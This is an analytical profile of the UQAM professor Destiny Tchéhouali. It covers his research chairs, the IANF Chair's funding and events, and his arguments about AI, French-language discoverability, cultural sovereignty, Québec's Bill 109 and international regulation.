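Tchéhouali is a professor at UQAM, where he holds a UNESCO chair and shares the Québec Research Chair on Francophone Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology (the IANF Chair) with Jonathan Roberge. He thinks AI could weaken francophone cultures and languages, and he wants governments to regulate AI together. His posts are well documented, but his arguments about AI are less so because the public record of them consists mostly of short quotations, one talk and the titles of other talks.

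### His current posts

The fullest list is in the programme for the study day on 20 March 2026 that launched *Mobilités connectées*, where UQAM (2026) gave him all three titles. In May, LATICCE's conference programme, *La découvrabilité en chantier* (2026), again listed him as a professor and UNESCO chair holder. De Petigny's interview article still presented him as holder of the IANF Chair in November. There is no sign that he has given up any of these posts, but no source shows whether he still directs ORISON, the observatory he founded in 2017.

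The UNESCO Chair in Communication and Technologies for Development long predates his time in it. According to *ORBI-INFO* (2025), the newsletter of Orbicom, the international network of UNESCO chairs in communication, former UN under-secretary-general Thérèse Paquet-Sévigny directed it in the 1990s, when it was the UNESCO-Bell Chair in Communication and International Development. A CV hosted by Université Grenoble Alpes (2016) lists Christian Agbobli, Tchéhouali's co-author on the 2020 study, as a co-holder of the chair.

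Magda Fusaro held the chair from 2007 until she became UQAM's rector in 2018, according to Orbicom's *Magda Fusaro named Vice President of the Canadian Commission for UNESCO* (2025). Tchéhouali therefore took over between 2018 and 13 March 2023, when he signed a letter as its holder. He joined the faculty in 2018, so he may have succeeded her directly, but the year he took over is undocumented. In the letter, he places the chair under the Montréal Institute of International Studies, a UQAM institute.

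The chair's best-documented activity is organising events. In March 2025, it held a public conference with the IANF Chair and LATICCE on research into discoverability in Québec and France. According to Orbicom, the topics included recommendation algorithms, artists' strategies and the effects of AI on the cultural industries, which are hard to distinguish from the IANF Chair's work. The March 2026 study day was closer to the UNESCO chair's title, with talks on generative AI among women students in francophone Africa, political disinformation in West Africa and mobile technology in African health projects. Tchéhouali was to open it with a critical look at what technology has done for development, the subject of his thesis.

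His membership of Obvia, the observatory of the social effects of AI, is unconfirmed. Obvia's page on *Arts, media and cultural diversity*, the research area closest to his own, doesn't name him. If he is a member, his membership category and research group are undocumented.

### The IANF Chair

In March 2023, the Québec government set aside $10 million (Canadian dollars, as throughout) for five research chairs on subjects specific to Québec. It announced the first three on 13 May 2024, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Programme des Chaires de recherche du Québec* (2024). Roberge and Tchéhouali won the chair on AI, and Vincent Larivière and Marie-Jean Meurs won another on the discoverability of scientific work in French. Roberge's employer, the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), a Québec research university, publicised his appointment on 6 June.

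INRS put the funding at $1.88 million over five years. FRQ's *Action concertée* (2024), a table of awards from Québec's research funding agency, gives the exact total as $1,889,831, from April 2024 to March 2029. Of this, $401,774 goes directly to the universities for indirect costs. The chair itself gets about $298,000 a year, as long as the National Assembly keeps approving the money. Its first postdoctoral post cost about $48,000 a year, so the budget can cover a few junior researchers, some studies and some events, but not the training of a large AI model.

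Chaire IANF's *Offre de financement post-doctoral*, the advertisement for that post, sets out three research themes:

- the scientific and technical world of AI in Québec;
- the social and cultural effects of platforms, including discoverability;
- governance, regulation and the future of public policy.

The advertisement lists seven other researchers, including Guillaume Blum and Romuald Jamet, who wrote the 2024 brief on discoverability with Tchéhouali, and Florence Millerand, who worked with him on young Québecers' viewing habits. Others are experts in law, management and communication. About forty collaborators support them, and the partners include the OIF's observatory of the French language and the médialab at Sciences Po in Paris. The chair has thus given money and a common programme to a group in which some members had already worked together.

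In *Jonathan Roberge to Head Research Chair in French-language AI and Digital Technologies* (Madoyan, 2024), Roberge explained the chair's purpose by saying that the predominance of English in AI and on platforms directly harmed the visibility of French-language content. Madoyan also reported plans for summer schools, symposia and an exhibition with the Society for Arts and Technology, the Montréal venue that hosted Tchéhouali's 2017 forum.

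The government consulted four of its ministries, including those for culture and the French language, about the chairs' aims and themes, and it expects the chairs to contribute to public policy. The government's involvement doesn't dictate their findings, and the research fund ran the selection. But the IANF Chair studies a problem its funder already believes exists, which is a reason to look closely at its evidence.

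### Are French-language works losing ground?

INRS writes in *A Promising First Cultural Forum on AI in the Francophonie* (2025) that the chair's research shows how francophone materials are "increasingly marginalized" on transnational platforms and under-represented by recommendation systems. The claim may be correct, but readers can't check it because INRS names no study and gives no method or figure. Researchers would have to make the same measurement on at least two dates to show that marginalisation is increasing. They would also need a baseline to show under-representation, which the published Deezer figure from 2020 lacked.

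Obvia's *L'IA face à la diversité linguistique et culturelle* (2026), a briefing note for public officials, cites figures on music from Québec's statistics institute. In 2024, francophone Québec artists accounted for only 4.6 per cent of the most-played streaming tracks in the province, but about four times that share of sales on CD and other physical formats.

The striking gap could arise because streaming services promote local music poorly, or because the people who still buy CDs are older and have always liked Québec singers more than younger listeners do. The figures don't cover what the services recommended.

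Obvia also reproduces figures from a government working group on Québec's audiovisual industry. Among people aged 12 to 24, foreign platforms took at least 98 per cent of the time spent on streaming services, leaving at most 2 per cent for Québec's own platforms. The figures don't measure how much French-language content young people watch, since Netflix and YouTube carry plenty of it.

### The Cultur'IA forum

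The chair's main public event so far was Cultur'IA, a forum on AI and culture in the Francophonie, in May 2025. The organisers timed it to lead into a conference of francophone culture ministers and wanted to involve governments in discussing how to govern AI. Nearly 80 people took part. Two Québec government officials attended the opening, as did Henri Monceau of the OIF, with whom Tchéhouali was then working in Geneva.

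INRS lists three panels, each with a question to answer:

- How can recommendation algorithms better promote francophone culture?
- How can AI systems reflect the languages and cultures of the Francophonie?
- What rules does generative AI need in cultural production?

Tchéhouali opened the forum with Roberge. In the remarks INRS published, he spoke of the risks AI poses to "the balance of our cultural models" and to the people and organisations that produce francophone culture. He also said researchers could not remain "mere spectators", fascinated by the opportunities AI offers, and should think about choices that would have a lasting effect on cultures and languages in Québec and elsewhere.

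In these remarks he raises concerns but makes no specific proposal. INRS called the forum a resounding success, but it is one of the two institutions behind the chair and so not a neutral judge. It reports that participants explored "actionable strategies" but doesn't name any.

### French in AI systems

His documented statements on AI deal with culture, language and governance, not with catastrophic risk or technical alignment.

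His fullest statement is his talk at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he compared the 6 per cent of online content in French with about 30 per cent in English. French ranked fourth, but he found this less reassuring than it sounds because, he said, the online world does not "spontaneously generate diversity".

The 6 per cent figure alone is weak evidence of under-representation. French speakers make up roughly 4 or 5 per cent of the world's population, so French has slightly more than its share of the web by that measure. Mactar Seck, of the UN Economic Commission for Africa, told the same session that the francophone space had more than a billion people, which would make 6 per cent look low, but most of those people don't speak French. Tchéhouali's case therefore depends on how recommendation systems treat the content, and the evidence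 on that has the gaps already described.

AI models add a second problem, which Obvia explains more fully than he has. Language models learn from text, and most online text is in English. Before training, software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. Common words tend to stay whole, while rarer ones break into fragments that carry less meaning. This affects Québec expressions even when a model handles Parisian French well. Obvia gives the example of a phone that "corrects" *je suis tanné* ("I'm fed up") to *talentueux* ("talented"). Some experts recommend smaller models adapted to Québec.

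Obvia also describes how Iceland's government and companies have worked with OpenAI to train models in Icelandic, starting with GPT-4. This is the best counterexample to the pessimistic view. Iceland has about 400,000 people, and if its language can get such attention, French should be able to get it too, without a campaign by dozens of governments.

This objection is quite strong for the quality of the models' French but weaker for culture, because an assistant can write perfect French and still recommend mainly American films. Iceland also depends on the goodwill of a foreign company. Its former prime minister still warned in November 2025 that AI and English-language media could kill Icelandic, according to a *Guardian* article that Obvia cites.

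### Cultural sovereignty

INRS presents the ability to develop AI that reflects a distinct culture, language and institutions as a matter of both digital and cultural sovereignty, and this argument underlies the chair. If foreign companies train the models and choose what those models recommend, Québec and other francophone societies lose some control over how their own culture is seen. The title of Tchéhouali's talk at the March 2026 study day uses the same vocabulary. It calls for better regulation of AI through international cooperation to protect cultural and linguistic diversity online, and presents cultural and digital sovereignty as what is at stake.

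Cost is an obvious difficulty, and a government can declare its AI sovereign while still renting the computers from an American company. Another talk on that day's programme, by Hanitra Randrianasolo-Rakotobe and Sylvain Chevallier, dealt with "sovereign AI" where resources are scarce. Its title lists computing power, data infrastructure and technological dependence among the problems.

At the Internet Governance Forum, Henri Verdier, France's digital ambassador, instead proposed treating digital resources as a commons that anyone may use and improve. He compared them to the French language, recalling that the leaders of Senegal, Tunisia, Niger and Cambodia had imposed on France the idea that French belonged to everyone who spoke it. The commons and sovereignty are compatible aims when the threat is a monopoly, but they can conflict over whether to release a national archive as training data,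 since a believer in the commons would publish it and a believer in sovereignty might first ask who will profit.

Tchéhouali has taken part in discussions of a cheaper approach, supplying good data to other people's AI. The programme for the LATICCE conference in May 2026 listed him in a session on certified cultural data for AI agents with Brice Armel Simeu, whose company was launching products there. The session was about the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets an AI assistant fetch information from outside services. If someone asked for new music from Benin, an assistant with access to a reliable catalogue could find the song by the invented singer in Cotonou, even though her distributor left the language field blank.

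This would not require building a francophone rival to the big models. But a company could still decide whether its assistant consulted the catalogue and how prominently it displayed the results. There is no record of what Tchéhouali said in the session.

### Regulating platforms

In December 2025, Québec's National Assembly adopted Bill 109, which adds a right to the discoverability of original French-language culture to the province's charter of rights. According to Obvia, the law also creates an office to enforce its rules and lets the government set quotas by regulation, which the OIF's texts had left out. Tchéhouali, Blum and Jamet had submitted their brief to the consultation that preceded the law, but its effect is undocumented.

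Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Université Laval, told ULaval nouvelles (2025) that platforms could easily evade a quota requiring a minimum percentage of content in French by using AI to subtitle American works and counting them. She proposed a law that promotes works originally created in French.

Tchéhouali has a partial answer to her point, though she was not addressing him. His report proposed quotas for local and national francophone works, and an American series with French subtitles would not count toward them. Bill 109 also refers to works of original French-language expression, which matches her proposal. The regulations still have to define that phrase, and AI makes this harder. A company could generate thousands of songs in French with no francophone artist involved, and the phrase, read literally, would cover them.

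The law may also be vulnerable in court. Broadcasting and streaming have traditionally been a federal responsibility in Canada, so it was unclear in January 2026 whether Québec could apply its rules. At the federal level, Canada's broadcasting regulator ordered foreign streaming services in 2024 to pay 5 per cent of their Canadian revenue to support the country's broadcasting system, but the payments stopped while the services waited for a ruling from the Federal Court of Appeal.

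Even a valid quota would control only what platforms offer. Obvia recommends rules that make algorithms favour local works, but it also wants governments to encourage people to look for those works. That seems sensible, since listeners can skip the songs a platform recommends.

### African and francophone states

The title of Tchéhouali's 2026 talk presents international cooperation as the main means of action. At the Internet Governance Forum, the speakers agreed that countries were too weak to face the big companies alone, but disagreed about what to do first. Boukar Michel, Chad's telecommunications minister, wanted a database of francophone language data for training AI. Seck wanted shared data centres and fibre networks, and noted that these need electricity. Tchéhouali focused on discoverability.

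His priority, discoverability, could be criticised because people first need Internet access and works first need to be digitised. The moderator noted that 2.6 billion people had no Internet access. Emmanuel Empeta, a member of parliament from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, added from the audience that Africa had plenty of data but had digitised little of it. An algorithm cannot recommend a recording that exists only on tape. Tchéhouali partly anticipated this criticism by calling discoverability a question of inclusion as well, and his earlier work was about access. Governments could also work on discoverability and these earlier steps at the same time, though poor ones would have to decide which to fund first.

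African governments face another dilemma, which Verdier attributed to Ghana's digital minister. If they keep their data closed, nobody will build AI for African needs, but if they open it, foreign companies may take the value. Pooling data through the OIF could improve their bargaining position, but the speakers did not agree on how to pay for it or share the proceeds.

More French in AI systems also wouldn't necessarily help speakers of other languages, such as Wolof. Seck counted about 250 local languages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 200 in Cameroon. Michel said that voice recognition worked much better in English than in French or African languages. Tchéhouali spoke at the forum of "our cultures, our languages" in the plural, and one of the Cultur'IA panels was about linguistic variety. The criticism applies more to Québec's new law, because it doesn't mention Indigenous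 languages.

The most concrete international proposal comes from UNESCO's reflection group on culture in the digital environment, which Tchéhouali cited in his 2024 slides. The group has recommended adding a digital protocol to the 2005 convention on cultural diversity. Unlike the OIF's texts, a protocol would bind the states that ratified it. But the United States, where most of the big platforms are based, has never joined the convention.
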